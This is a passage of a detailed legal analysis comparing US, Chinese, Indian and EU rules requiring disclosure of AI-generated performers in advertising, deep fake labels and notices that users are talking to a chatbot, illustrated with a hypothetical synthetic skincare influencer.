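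The comparison works well for a generated man who waves from a generated car. Viewers know that the people in car commercials are performing, and they learn nothing about the car from whether the man is real. The comparison works badly for skin cream, hair dye or clothes. A human actor has real skin, and a dress has to fit a human model somehow, so the picture contains some evidence about the product even if the model doesn't use it outside the shoot. A picture of a generated model contains no such evidence. The Senate committee made part of this argument when it wrote that a synthetic performer can have a flawlessness that is impossible in real life.

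The committee's second reason was that some consumers may want to know whether a company hires human actors before they buy from it. SAG-AFTRA made much the same point in its letter of support. A materiality test limited to the product would have ruled out this reason, because a shopper who avoids generated actors on principle is not mistaken about the product.

### Cases at the edge

A cartoon mascot such as Nobody Sausage needs no label in either state as long as no one intends it to pass for a human. Neither law lists exempt characters, so a stylised woman like Lu is harder to classify. California's rule applies only where there is a "realistic impression" of a human performance, which Lu's animated look probably does not give. New York's definition does not mention realism. It depends on the impression the maker intended, and Croke Fairchild warns that a stylised digital human can qualify.

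The two laws also treat older animation methods differently. California's law applies only to performers made at least partly with generative AI. An artist who models a photorealistic woman by hand in 3D software, as Miquela's makers did in 2016, does not need to label her in California, even though she could look identical to an AI-generated performer. New York's phrase "a software algorithm" may cover that artist's work, but no court has decided.

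Whether an AI voice-over requires disclosure depends mainly on the medium. New York exempts audio-only advertisements, so an AI voice in a podcast advertisement needs no disclosure there. It will need one in California, where the law expressly includes voices and off-camera narration. New York's law is unclear about an AI voice over ordinary video footage, because the audio-only exemption does not obviously apply, but a voice alone may not be a "visual" performance. In California, an advertiser using an AI narrator and human actors should avoid the second sample sentence, because "no human performer is depicted" would be false.

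A digital copy of a real model falls outside both definitions if the model is recognisable. H&M's digital twins would therefore need no label under these laws, although the pictures are as artificial as the Guess advertisement and the model may never have worn the clothes. Other laws protect the person copied. New York's Fashion Workers Act restricts AI replicas of models made without their express consent, according to *New York Governor Signs Bill Requiring Disclosure of AI-Generated Performers in Advertising*, published by the advertising agencies' association 4A's. California strengthened its protection in September 2026 with SB 1111, which Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) describes as adding digital replicas to the state's law on commercial use of a person's likeness. A model who has consented and been paid has no complaint, but shoppers still do not know that the picture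 is synthetic.

The boundary is also hard to apply to little-known models. Friends might recognise a digital copy of the model when nobody else would, and neither law specifies who has to recognise it. If an advertiser alters the copy until even friends cannot recognise the model, Croke Fairchild thinks it may become a synthetic performer.

Finally, a post by a brand-owned persona can still be an advertisement without a fee or an "#ad" tag, as with a video of a morning routine that shows the brand's moisturiser on the shelf. California's definition covers anything "reasonably expected to induce" a purchase, and New York's covers an advertisement for the seller's own products in any medium. A video of the same character feeding a cat, with no product in sight, is probably not an advertisement in either state. Followers could therefore watch the persona for weeks before seeing the first label,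 and the unlabelled videos may do much to convince them that the character is a person.

### Compelled speech

A law that forces a business to make a disclosure raises a First Amendment question, because the amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. The advertising industry has already objected to SB 1050 on these lines, arguing that it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech," as MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) reports.

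American courts protect advertising less strongly than political speech. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 decision in *Central Hudson*, a state may restrict truthful advertising for a lawful product only if the restriction directly advances a substantial state interest and goes no further than necessary. Requiring an advertiser to add facts is usually easier to justify than restricting what it says, and the Court set a less demanding test for such requirements in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* in 1985.

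Zauderer was an Ohio lawyer whose advertisement promised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. It did not mention that they might still owe court costs, which many readers would not have distinguished from fees. The Court upheld Ohio's requirement that he disclose this. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in an advertisement if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

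Supporters say the synthetic performer label easily fits this test. "No human performer is depicted" is true or false, takes 30 characters and expresses no view about AI. California's legislature wrote into SB 1050 that it intended "a purely factual commercial disclosure." That statement does not bind a court, but it shows which test the drafters hoped would apply. New York's exemption for film and television advertisements was also meant to ease First Amendment concerns, according to a *Variety* report cited by PYMNTS.

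Opponents could challenge the rule on two grounds. One is that it requires disclosure without proof of deception, whereas *Zauderer* concerned a misleading advertisement. In *International Dairy Foods v. Amestoy* (1996), the federal appeals court that covers New York considered a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a synthetic growth hormone. The court held that consumer curiosity alone was not a strong enough interest to justify compelling the dairies to speak. An advertiser could argue that a viewer's wish to know whether an actor is human is also just curiosity. But in 2001 the same court applied *Zauderer* to uphold Vermont's labels on light bulbs containing mercury, although their purpose was to reduce pollution, not to prevent deception.

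Challengers could also argue that the disclosure requirement is too burdensome. In 2019 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked a San Francisco law requiring health warnings to fill a fifth of certain advertisements for sugary drinks, because the city had not shown that a smaller warning would be ineffective. SB 1050 sets no minimum size, and its sample sentences are short, so this argument looks weak except for very small or very brief advertisements. New York does not define "conspicuously", which gives advertisers freedom but also lets them object that they cannot tell what the law requires.

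The label requirement seems likely to survive a court challenge when it applies to a generated woman selling face cream, because people can easily be misled about what they are looking at. New York's coverage of background figures is harder to defend. A court could strike down the rule for background figures alone, since both laws contain a severability clause, which keeps the remaining provisions in force.

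### Whether federal law will override the states

Hours after Hochul signed New York's law on 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI. It directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatens to withhold some federal broadband and discretionary funding from states with "onerous" ones. It also asks the Commerce Department to identify laws that violate the First Amendment by compelling AI developers or deployers to disclose information. Opponents of the synthetic performer laws could argue that they fall into this category.

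According to Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026), the administration may decide that a duty to disclose synthetic performers falls outside the order's purpose, which is to avoid a patchwork of burdensome rules for the AI industry. The duty falls on companies that advertise, and it does not restrict how anyone builds or trains a model.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Federal law overrides, or preempts, state law when Congress passes a statute to that effect or gives an agency the power to do it. Congress has done neither for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A court could still strike down section 396-b or SB 1050, but it would do so on First Amendment grounds, and the order would add little to the case.

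The political dispute continues. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that AI executives met Trump in late September to endorse industry self-regulation while Newsom was considering the year's last AI bills. Newsom had signed SB 1050 two weeks earlier. Advertisers have to follow New York's law now and prepare for California's.

### Labels on content of every kind

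China's and India's rules apply to AI-generated content whether it is an advertisement or a personal recording. The EU's AI Act takes a related approach with its label for deep fakes.

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies. The measures require two kinds of label. People can see or hear an explicit label, such as words on a picture, a notice at the start of a video or a spoken prompt in an audio clip. Explicit labels are compulsory for services that could confuse the public, including those that generate faces, synthesise voices or simulate a human in conversation. An implicit label is metadata in the file that records that the content is synthetic and which provider made it.

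The company that provides the AI tool adds the labels, the platform checks for them, and the person who posts the content must declare that it is synthetic. If a customer asks for a version without the visible label, the provider may supply it as long as the user agreement makes the customer responsible for labelling. The provider must then keep records for at least six months. An advertiser can therefore get an image without the visible label for editing, but must still declare that it is synthetic when publishing it. The measures also prohibit maliciously removing, altering or forging labels.

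China has since added a rule for livestream shopping. Under measures that took effect in February 2026, sellers who use an AI-generated presenter must keep telling viewers that the presenter is artificial. Viewers who join late would miss a notice shown only at the start.

An amendment to India's Information Technology Rules took effect on 20 February 2026. It covers "synthetically generated information," meaning artificial or altered audio and visual material that appears real and that people are likely to take for a real person or event. The definition excludes routine editing, such as colour correction. Services that let people create such material must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata that identifies its origin. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and display a label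 on synthetic uploads. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic material risks losing its legal immunity for what users post. The government's 2025 draft required the label to cover at least 10% of the picture, but the final rules dropped that minimum.

These laws cover several things that the American ones don't. The video of a virtual influencer feeding a cat needs a label in China and India even though it advertises nothing. So does a digital copy of a real model, because the test is how the picture was made, not whether the person in it exists. But this breadth makes the label vague. "AI-generated" on a fashion photograph might mean that the model is invented, that the model is real but the dress is not, or that software replaced the beach behind them. Shoppers are more likely to want to know whether the photograph shows a real person, which California's "no human performer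 is depicted" makes clear.

India also has an advertising code that names virtual influencers, which the FTC declined to do in its Guides. The Advertising Standards Council of India, the industry's self-regulatory body, adopted guidelines for influencers in 2021. They require a virtual influencer to tell consumers, upfront and prominently, that they are not interacting with a real human being, in addition to the usual label for paid content. The consumer affairs ministry's 2023 guide to endorsements likewise requires virtual influencers to disclose material connections. The council's code is less binding on advertisers than a statute, but it required both identity and commercial disclosures about five years before New York's law took effect.

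### Mara on video and in the chat

A video in which Mara applies the serum needs a disclosure in New York now and in California from January, because the brand knows that Mara is artificial and Mara is in the foreground demonstrating the product. A still photograph of Mara holding the bottle needs a disclosure in New York but perhaps not in California. A typed recommendation in the private chat contains no performance, so neither law clearly applies, even if Mara's face appears in the corner of the screen. New York exempts a voice message because it is audio, but California's law might cover it if a court accepts that sending a message to one follower counts as publishing an advertisement. The brand could satisfy California's law in the video with the words "no human performer is depicted," but those words would not tell followers who owns Mara.

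## Labelling synthetic people under the EU AI Act

The European Union requires a realistic synthetic advertisement to carry both a mark that software can detect and a label that people can see. Both duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. As in India, content that looks real needs a visible label even if it advertises nothing, so the rule also covers a virtual influencer's unsponsored videos.

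Article 50 leaves several terms open to interpretation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, dated 20 July 2026, recommend an interpretation to companies and regulators. Whether invented influencers need a visible label depends on how the guidelines interpret the word "existing."

### Providers and deployers

A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority for anything other than a personal, non-professional activity.

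Suppose the brand behind Mara subscribes to a commercial video generator. Someone in its marketing department uses it to make a 20-second clip in which Mara smooths serum onto one cheek in front of a bathroom mirror. The company that sells the generator is the provider, and Article 50(2) requires it to mark the clip in a form that software can read. The brand is the deployer, and Article 50(4) requires it to tell viewers that the clip is artificial if it is a deep fake. The employee who typed the prompt has no separate duty. (Article 50 also covers chatbots and systems that read people's emotions or sort them by physical traits.)

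A business can be both a provider and a deployer. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies an existing generator, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system. This could apply to operators of virtual influencers, who often adapt an image model so that it produces the same face every time. Uploading reference pictures with each prompt does not modify the model, but an operator that retrains the model on those pictures may have taken on the provider's marking duty without realising it.

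A deployer based outside the EU still has to comply if it foresees that people in the EU will see the content, and the Commission treats posting a deep fake on the open internet as foreseeing this. The exception for personal use does not cover someone who runs a virtual influencer from home and regularly earns money from it.

### The mark that software reads

The provider's duty covers synthetic images, audio, video and text, whether or not they show a person. Article 50(2) requires the marks and the tools that detect them to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. "Robust" means detection still works after someone crops or compresses the file, or deliberately attacks the mark. "Interoperable" means it works across different companies' systems.

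No single technique currently meets all four requirements. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, therefore calls for providers to combine digitally signed metadata attached to the file with an imperceptible watermark in the picture or sound. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs no mark.

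Only the finished output of an advertising production process needs marks, not drafts that stay inside it. Standard editing is also exempt, so a brand can use software to remove red-eye or slightly correct the colours in a photograph of a real model without triggering the duty. Changing the model's skin colour or body shape does trigger it. The German law firm Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* (2026) points out that a "minor" colour adjustment can itself change a model's skin colour significantly. This makes the exception awkward to apply to skin cream advertisements.

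The provider must also make a detection tool available. For these marks, the European Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when somebody opens the tool to check the content. A viewer who never thinks to check Mara's face therefore learns nothing from the mark, and a deployer cannot use it in place of a visible label.

A late amendment to the Act gave providers of generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to start marking the output. The extension did not apply to visible labels, so for four months a brand could have to label a video that the generator's provider did not yet have to mark.

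### What counts as a deep fake

Article 3(60) defines deep fakes more broadly than everyday use, where the term usually means a forged video of a politician or a celebrity. The definition covers images, audio and video that AI has generated or manipulated, that resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events," and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful." Zolynski (2026), in *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*, calls this definition very comprehensive. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) had already criticised it for leaving too much scope.

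A deep fake must be made or altered by AI, so a character that an artist models by hand in 3D software does not count, however lifelike it looks. The Miquela of 2016 would therefore need no label under the Act or under California law. Typed messages are not deep fakes either, because the definition covers only images, audio and video.

The resemblance has to be "appreciable," a word from the Act's preamble. The European Commission takes this to mean a high level of similarity, which the deployer judges by comparing the content with what it simulates. The two need not be identical.

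In the AI Act's definition of a deep fake, "persons" includes digital replicas of real people. H&M's digital twins can therefore be deep fakes in the EU, although they need no label in New York or California. "Objects" includes consumer goods, so an advertisement can be a deep fake even if it shows no people. The Commission's example is a generated picture that makes a product look better than it really is. A photograph of a real car in front of a generated landscape is not a deep fake, as long as the picture does not mislead people about the car.

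The last part of the definition, about false appearance, is the closest Article 50(4) comes to the deception test American advertisers wanted in California. This part does not depend on the deployer's intentions. Content can meet it by falsely appearing either authentic, for instance when no real human took part, or truthful, when what it depicts is wrong. The Commission looks at the whole context, including what the audience expects. Photorealism makes content more likely to count as a deep fake but does not prove that it is one. Talking mice that argue about cheese in a cheese commercial do not qualify. Nobody Sausage would not either, and Lu's animated look probably keeps that character outside the definition too.

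The relevant audience is broader than the "average consumer" of EU advertising law. If a deployer can foresee that children, elderly people or others with little knowledge of AI will see the content, the content may need a label even if it would fool only them.

A photorealistic persona can't easily avoid the label by being widely known to be artificial. Mara's regular followers may know that Mara is software, but the posts also reach strangers, including fourteen-year-olds. The brand can't argue that its own "AI" label keeps people from being fooled, because then using the label would remove the duty to use it. It is more sensible to judge the clip by how it would look without the label.

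### Whether an invented person "exists"

Mara was not copied from anyone. If "existing persons" means particular people, living or dead, Mara's face does not make the clip at the mirror a deep fake, and the brand can post it without a label. The same would be true of Aitana López and of the generated "customers" in many video advertisements.

The European Commission rejects that reading in paragraph 113 of its guidelines. In its view, a simulated person need only resemble someone who exists, "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed in reality." The Commission includes "realistic AI-generated human avatars or personas" among the persons covered. It excludes things that defy nature and could not mislead anyone, such as dragons or elephants driving cars.

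The draft guidelines contained the same interpretation, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, and the Commission kept it after a public consultation. Davis+Gilbert, an American firm that advises advertisers, calls the result "a much broader definition."

The Commission bases its argument on the purpose of the rule, which is to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud. Of these, only impersonation requires copying a real person. A generated dermatologist can mislead a patient just as badly with an invented face as with a copied one. A rule that covered only likenesses of real people would also give advertisers another reason to invent people, which is already cheaper than hiring them and requires nobody's consent. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because any generated face might resemble a real person, and a regulator would have to find that person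 before it could require a label.

The wording also gives supporters some help. The definition refers to existing "events," yet the typical fake event never happened. If a generated video of a warehouse fire is a deep fake even though there was no fire, "existing" cannot mean that the particular thing shown has to be real. It would have to mean something like "of a kind that exists," which certainly describes Mara.

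The textual objection to the Commission's explanation of "existing" as "realistic" is that it makes "existing" almost redundant. Legislators who wanted to cover every realistic person could have written "realistic." Dragons would be excluded anyway, since hardly anyone would take a dragon for authentic footage. "Resembles" also becomes hard to apply, because deployers are supposed to compare the content with the subject it simulates, and Mara has no such subject. New York and California avoided the problem by including invented people in their definitions. The AI Act has no such provision, and courts tend to be wary of stretching the wording of a rule that carries large fines.

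Both sides have a reasonable case. The purpose argument seems stronger, because the narrow reading would exempt a very common way of deceiving people with generated video, and the EU's Court of Justice usually considers a law's purpose alongside its wording. But the guidelines are not binding, as the Commission acknowledges, and only the Court can give an authoritative interpretation. The question would most likely reach it from a national court, perhaps after a brand appealed against a fine, and an answer could take years. Until then, a brand that relies on the narrow reading risks a fine to avoid putting a two-letter label in the corner of a video.

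### When an agency makes the advertisement

Many brands do not use the AI generator themselves. Under paragraph 14 of the European Commission's guidelines, a company that commissions an advertisement is not a deployer if it does not decide or control whether and how the agency uses AI. The agency that makes those decisions is the deployer and has to label the result. This avoids the gap that the New York and California laws leave for agencies.

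A brand that asks an agency for a video of Mara, its synthetic persona, has already decided that the agency will use AI, so it can hardly claim that it merely commissioned a video. A company is a deployer if it is responsible for the decision to use an AI system and for how the system is used, even if it has no technical control of the software. It remains the deployer when contractors operate the system on its behalf and under its control.

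If a brand asks an agency for "a young woman applying the serum" and approves the finished film without asking whether the woman is real or AI-generated, it is probably not a deployer under the Commission's wording. It might be one if it had approved a storyboard that said "AI talent." A sponsor that pays for a post by Aitana López may be in a similar position to the brand that didn't ask, if it leaves the choice and use of the software to The Clueless. But the sponsor knows that the character is artificial, and its claim not to be a deployer gets weaker the more it dictates about the picture.

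A magazine, broadcaster or platform that only carries an advertisement is not a deployer. The Commission encourages these businesses to preserve labels, and it expects deployers to take proportionate steps to keep labels visible, for example through their contracts with distributors. Deployers are therefore partly responsible if a label disappears when a partner crops the video for another format.

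### Advertisements as creative works

Article 50(4) sets a lighter disclosure duty for deep fakes in works that are "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. A film with a digitally de-aged actor must still disclose this, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the film. Advertisers have an interest in this provision. EASA (2026), the European advertising self-regulation body, argued in its contribution on the Code of Practice that the deep fake duty particularly affects its sector.

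Most product advertising will not qualify for the lighter treatment. In paragraph 122, the European Commission interprets "evidently" strictly and excludes content that is exclusively informative or commercial and recognisable as such. Two of its examples of excluded content are close to Mara's daily work: a teleshopping-style video of simulated consumers using a product, and a realistic synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product in a video that focuses solely on what the product does. The second example also confirms that the Commission regards synthetic influencers as deep fakes, since it appears in a list of deep fakes that don't get the lighter treatment.

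Gleiss Lutz concludes that content with a primarily commercial purpose is excluded from the exemption, even if the campaign has an avant-garde style. This is slightly stricter than the guidelines, which accept that some advertisements may be evidently creative or fictional in specific situations. A perfume film in which a generated woman walks across a ceiling might be one. But if content is both informative and creative, the Commission wants the informative side to prevail, so the film could lose its exemption if a voice-over lists the ingredients.

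Advertisers would not gain much from the lighter regime anyway. Under the European Commission's Code, a creative work still needs an "AI" label that people can notice by the time they first see the deep fake. The main difference is that the label can go next to the picture or in the opening credits instead of on the image itself.

### When the label must appear and what it looks like

Article 50(5) requires the disclosure to be clear, distinguishable and available at the latest when a person first encounters the content. For deep fakes, the European Commission applies this to every person and every piece of content separately, so a follower who saw a label on one video needs another on the next. A disclosure in an account's biography or in the terms of use is therefore not enough. If viewers are likely to join a video partway through, the deployer should repeat the disclosure where possible.

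The Act does not prescribe a label design, but deployers that sign the European Commission's Code agree to use the capital letters "AI" as the main visual element, or the equivalent in another language where national law requires it. The label must stay visible long enough for people to notice it without clicking on anything or paying sustained attention. The Code suggests placing it in the top right corner. In a video, the label must appear at the start, again after any interruption such as an advertising break, and at regular intervals where possible. The Code recommends, but does not require, keeping it on screen throughout.

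An audio deep fake needs a short spoken disclaimer at the beginning, and a visual label too if the listener has a screen. Gleiss Lutz thinks even an anonymous synthetic voice can be a deep fake if it sounds real, so a podcast advertisement that New York exempts may need a disclosure in the EU.

The EU also offers free icons: "AI generated" for fully synthetic content, "AI modified" for altered content, and a plain "AI" icon to which deployers can add their own text or an interactive layer. The annex to the European Commission's Code describes user tests in several member states. People noticed all the designs, but versions with a written explanation were significantly more noticeable and clear than those without, which is why two of the icons have an extra word. The annex gives no sample sizes or scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

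Like China's and India's labels, the icons do not make clear which part of a picture is artificial, even with the extra word. The Code encourages deployers of altered content to explain what the software changed, but does not require it. It also describes the label as information about where content came from, not about whether to trust it.

### Signatories, supervisors and fines

The Code came out on 10 June 2026. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Of the 266, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 had signed both. The providers include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and the avatar company Synthesia. TikTok, which offers advertisers its own avatar tool, was not on the list.

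Advertising companies are better represented among the deployers. Seven offices of the agency network McCann, all in the Balkans, have signed. Dentsu announced in August that it was the first global advertising holding company to sign. The luxury brand Bulgari has also signed.

If a company signs the Code, regulators will focus on whether it follows the Code, and they may treat its efforts as a reason to reduce a fine. Signing does not prove that the company complies with the law. Companies that have not signed can comply in other ways, but the European Commission expects them to justify their methods, for instance by comparing them with the Code measure by measure. It also warns that they may get more requests for information.

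National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the rules can complain to them. In August, Gleiss Lutz reported that Germany's implementing law was still going through the legislative process. The firm also expects competitors and consumer organisations to take legal action, which they could do without waiting for a regulator to act.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a cosmetics group with €2 billion in sales could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever figure is lower. A small brand with €40 million in sales could be fined at most €1.2 million, still far more than New York's $1,000 for a first violation.

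Deep fakes generated before 2 August 2026 do not need labels retroactively. An influencer's old posts can therefore stay unlabelled, and some accounts will show years of unlabelled pictures alongside labelled ones. The Commission expressly requires labels for texts on matters of public interest published after that date, even if AI wrote them earlier. It does not say the same about deep fakes, so a brand with a stock of images generated in July might argue that it can keep posting them without labels, though the Commission encourages voluntary labelling.

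### Mara's clip, selfies and captions

If the Commission is right about "existing," the clip at the mirror needs a visible "AI" label from its first appearance, in addition to the generator's hidden mark. A generated selfie that Mara sends privately to one follower would then need a visible label too, because the deep fake rule also covers unpublished content. A typed recommendation in the same chat needs no deep fake label, and a reply of two or three sentences is too short to need a watermark under the Code. A public caption claiming that the serum helps with eczema might need its own AI disclosure because it is text about public health, unless a person at the brand has properly reviewed it and the brand takes editorial responsibility. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also requires the brand to make clear that it owns Mara.

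## Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Most replies in a private chat are plain text, with no face or voice to label, so the rules on synthetic performers and deep fakes rarely apply to them. Several governments have written separate rules that require software to identify itself as a machine in conversation. Anyone drafting such a rule has to decide what triggers the disclosure, when it first appears, how often the software must repeat it, and what the software must answer when a user asks whether it is human.

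### California's bot law of 2018

The American rules began with California's SB 1001, which took effect in July 2019. Legislators were worried about automated accounts posing as voters and customers on social media. The law prohibits using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator that clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

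These conditions make SB 1001 narrow. If a customer believes that a skincare bot is a woman, but the bot correctly lists a serum's ingredients, a prosecutor would struggle to show deception about the content because the customer is wrong only about the speaker. The case would be stronger if the bot wrote "I've used this every night since June," but the prosecutor would still have to prove what the operator intended. The law also defines a bot as an account where software does all or substantially all of the posting, so an operator could argue that the law doesn't cover an account if an employee approves each message. Prosecutors have made little visible use of SB 1001.

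### Four state laws on companions

The newer state laws address a different problem, which is that users of AI companions often know they are talking to software and become attached to it anyway. New York's companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. Washington's governor signed a similar law on 24 March 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, and Oregon's governor signed another a week later. Both take effect on 1 January 2027.

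The table's New York column draws on the definitions in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* and the notice rule in the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025). The other three columns summarise the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026).

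| | New York | California | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Simulates a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters | Gives human-like responses, can meet social needs and can sustain a relationship | Nearly the same as New York | Gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship |
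| Trigger | Every companion interaction | A reasonable person would be misled into believing the chatbot is human | A reasonable person would believe it is a natural person | Every companion interaction |
| Timing for adults | At the start (at most once a day), then every three hours | None stated | None stated | At the start, then every three hours |
| Minors | No separate notice rule | If the operator knows: a disclosure, then a reminder every three hours, with advice to take a break | The same, if the operator knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor | At the start, then every hour, if the operator knows or the chatbot is directed to minors |
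| If the user asks | No rule | No rule | No misrepresentation to minors | No claiming to be human, to anyone |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Anyone who suffers an injury in fact | Anyone who loses money or property or suffers another injury in fact | Attorney general and private plaintiffs, under the Consumer Protection Act |
| Money at stake | Civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The same as California | Actual damages, with no fixed minimum |

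California's column describes SB 243 as enacted. A bill to amend the law's disclosure section was before an Assembly committee in July 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300*.

*Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that a company that complies with California's law may still break Oregon's or Washington's. Those two states go beyond disclosure and also restrict manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged.

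### Which chatbots count as companions

California and Washington define a companion chatbot by its capabilities. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, a Future of Privacy Forum chart, that this definition may include tutors and general assistants whose main purpose is something else. New York and Oregon cover only systems designed to do three things: remember users, ask unprompted questions such as "How are you feeling today?", and keep up conversations about users' personal lives. A brand might therefore avoid the New York and Oregon laws by removing the unprompted questions and keeping the other two features.

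All four laws exclude customer service, but the scope of the exclusion differs. New York excludes a system that a business uses "solely" for customer service or "to strictly provide users with information" about its products. California excludes a bot used "only" for customer service. In Washington, a customer service bot loses the exclusion if it both sustains a relationship and produces replies likely to stir the user's emotions.

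Lu's WhatsApp service would probably qualify for the exclusion in all of these states if Magalu offered it there. The software remembers a customer's shopping history, but the conversation is mostly about products such as refrigerators. A friendlier sales assistant is a harder case. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, published before Governor Newsom signed SB 243, describes a hypothetical hotel that hopes guests will like its chatbot concierge enough to keep chatting and perhaps book a longer stay. The law firm warns that the bill could make such an assistant a serious legal liability.

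The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that SB 243 applies to anyone who makes a covered chatbot available to users, as well as to developers. A brand that offers such a chatbot is therefore covered even if it bought the technology from another company.

The EU does not have to define a companion, because Article 50(1) of the AI Act applies to any AI system intended to interact directly with people, including customer service bots, companions, avatars and social media bots. The interaction has to go both ways. A program that sends the same scripted reply to every message is not an AI system, and the European Commission also excludes recommender systems and virtual try-on tools.

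Operators of virtual influencers sometimes have a language model draft private replies and an employee send them. The Commission's guidelines are stricter about this arrangement than SB 1001. Under the guidelines, operators are not exempt from disclosure just because a human could step in. Replies written by AI need a disclosure unless humans properly review and send them and are the main people the user is talking to. An employee who approves 500 messages an hour has about seven seconds for each, which is probably too little for a proper review.

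### Who has to be fooled

Under California's SB 243, an operator must give adult users a notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. This makes sense for a chatbot hidden behind a woman's photograph on a dating site. But Replika advertises itself as an AI companion, so its operator can argue that no reasonable person would be misled and that it doesn't have to notify adults in California. New York requires operators to notify users on every day they use the app.

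California's approach spares people from being told what they already know. Its weakness is that the operator first judges whether its own product is misleading, and a user who disagrees has to prove it in court. New York's rule is cruder but much easier to check, because an investigator can open the app, start a conversation and see whether the notice appears.

The EU's rule falls between the two. Article 50(1) requires notice unless the artificial nature of the interaction is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect." The provider must show that this exception applies. Under paragraphs 42 to 45 of the European Commission's guidelines, the provider first identifies the system's likely users, including people it did not target, and then considers what an average member of that group would notice.

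The Commission would allow the exception only where there is "almost no doubt left" that the user is talking to a machine. People's general awareness that chatbots exist does not count, because they may still not recognise one. A human profile picture, natural writing and highly personalised replies all make a machine harder to recognise. The provider cannot rely on the exception if the service can be used by children, elderly people or others who may not recognise the machine.

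That leaves few cases. The Commission accepts a coding assistant available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player game where no other human could be taking part. It rejects a lifelike robotic pet and an ordinary helpdesk chatbot.

Suppose a survey found that 30% of a chatbot's users thought a human was typing. In the EU the provider would clearly need a notice, and in New York the survey would be irrelevant. In California the need for a notice would be open to dispute. The state's courts have held in false advertising cases that a claim can mislead reasonable consumers if it fools a significant portion of them, even if most see through it. It is uncertain whether they would read SB 243's "would be misled" as broadly.

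The Commission's reading is open to challenge too. The standard in Article 50(1) comes from EU consumer law, which treats the average consumer as fairly capable, and a companion app with "AI" in its name might meet it. The guidelines add children and elderly people to the audience, which almost eliminates the exception for consumer products. Article 50 itself requires providers to inform people "in a clear and distinguishable manner," and one sentence at the start of a chat is so easy to add that few companies are likely to contest it.

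### What the notice has to contain

New York requires the simplest message, that the user "is not communicating with a human." The operator may say or write it, as long as it is clear and conspicuous. California and Washington require a notice that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human.

The European Commission leaves the wording to providers but lists several notices that are insufficient on their own in paragraph 38:

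- a disclosure that appears only in the terms and conditions or in a web address
- a watermark or metadata that the user cannot see
- an ambiguous word such as "assistant"
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"

The fourth example fails because it does not tell users which part of the website is AI. A shop might use AI to sort its search results while humans answer its messages. Aitana López's "virtual soul" would probably fail too, for the same reason that "assistant" does. The Commission suggests a plain banner, "You are interacting with an AI system," with a lasting label near the text box. On a telephone call, the system should say at the start that it is AI, because a distinctive tone is not enough.

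If children may use the system, they have to be able to understand the notice. Oregon's law uses the phrase "artificially generated output," which might satisfy an Oregon court but would mean little to a nine-year-old.

The provider of the AI system must build all this in. A brand that launches the chatbot under its own name is the provider. If the brand only adds a supplier's finished chatbot to its website, the supplier may be the provider.

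### First notice and reminders

An opening notice soon scrolls out of sight, so the usual solution is to repeat it at set intervals. New York and Washington require a reminder after every three hours of continuing interaction, and Washington shortens this to one hour for minors. In a continuous chat of six and a half hours, an adult in Washington would get three notices, including the opening one, and a minor would get seven.

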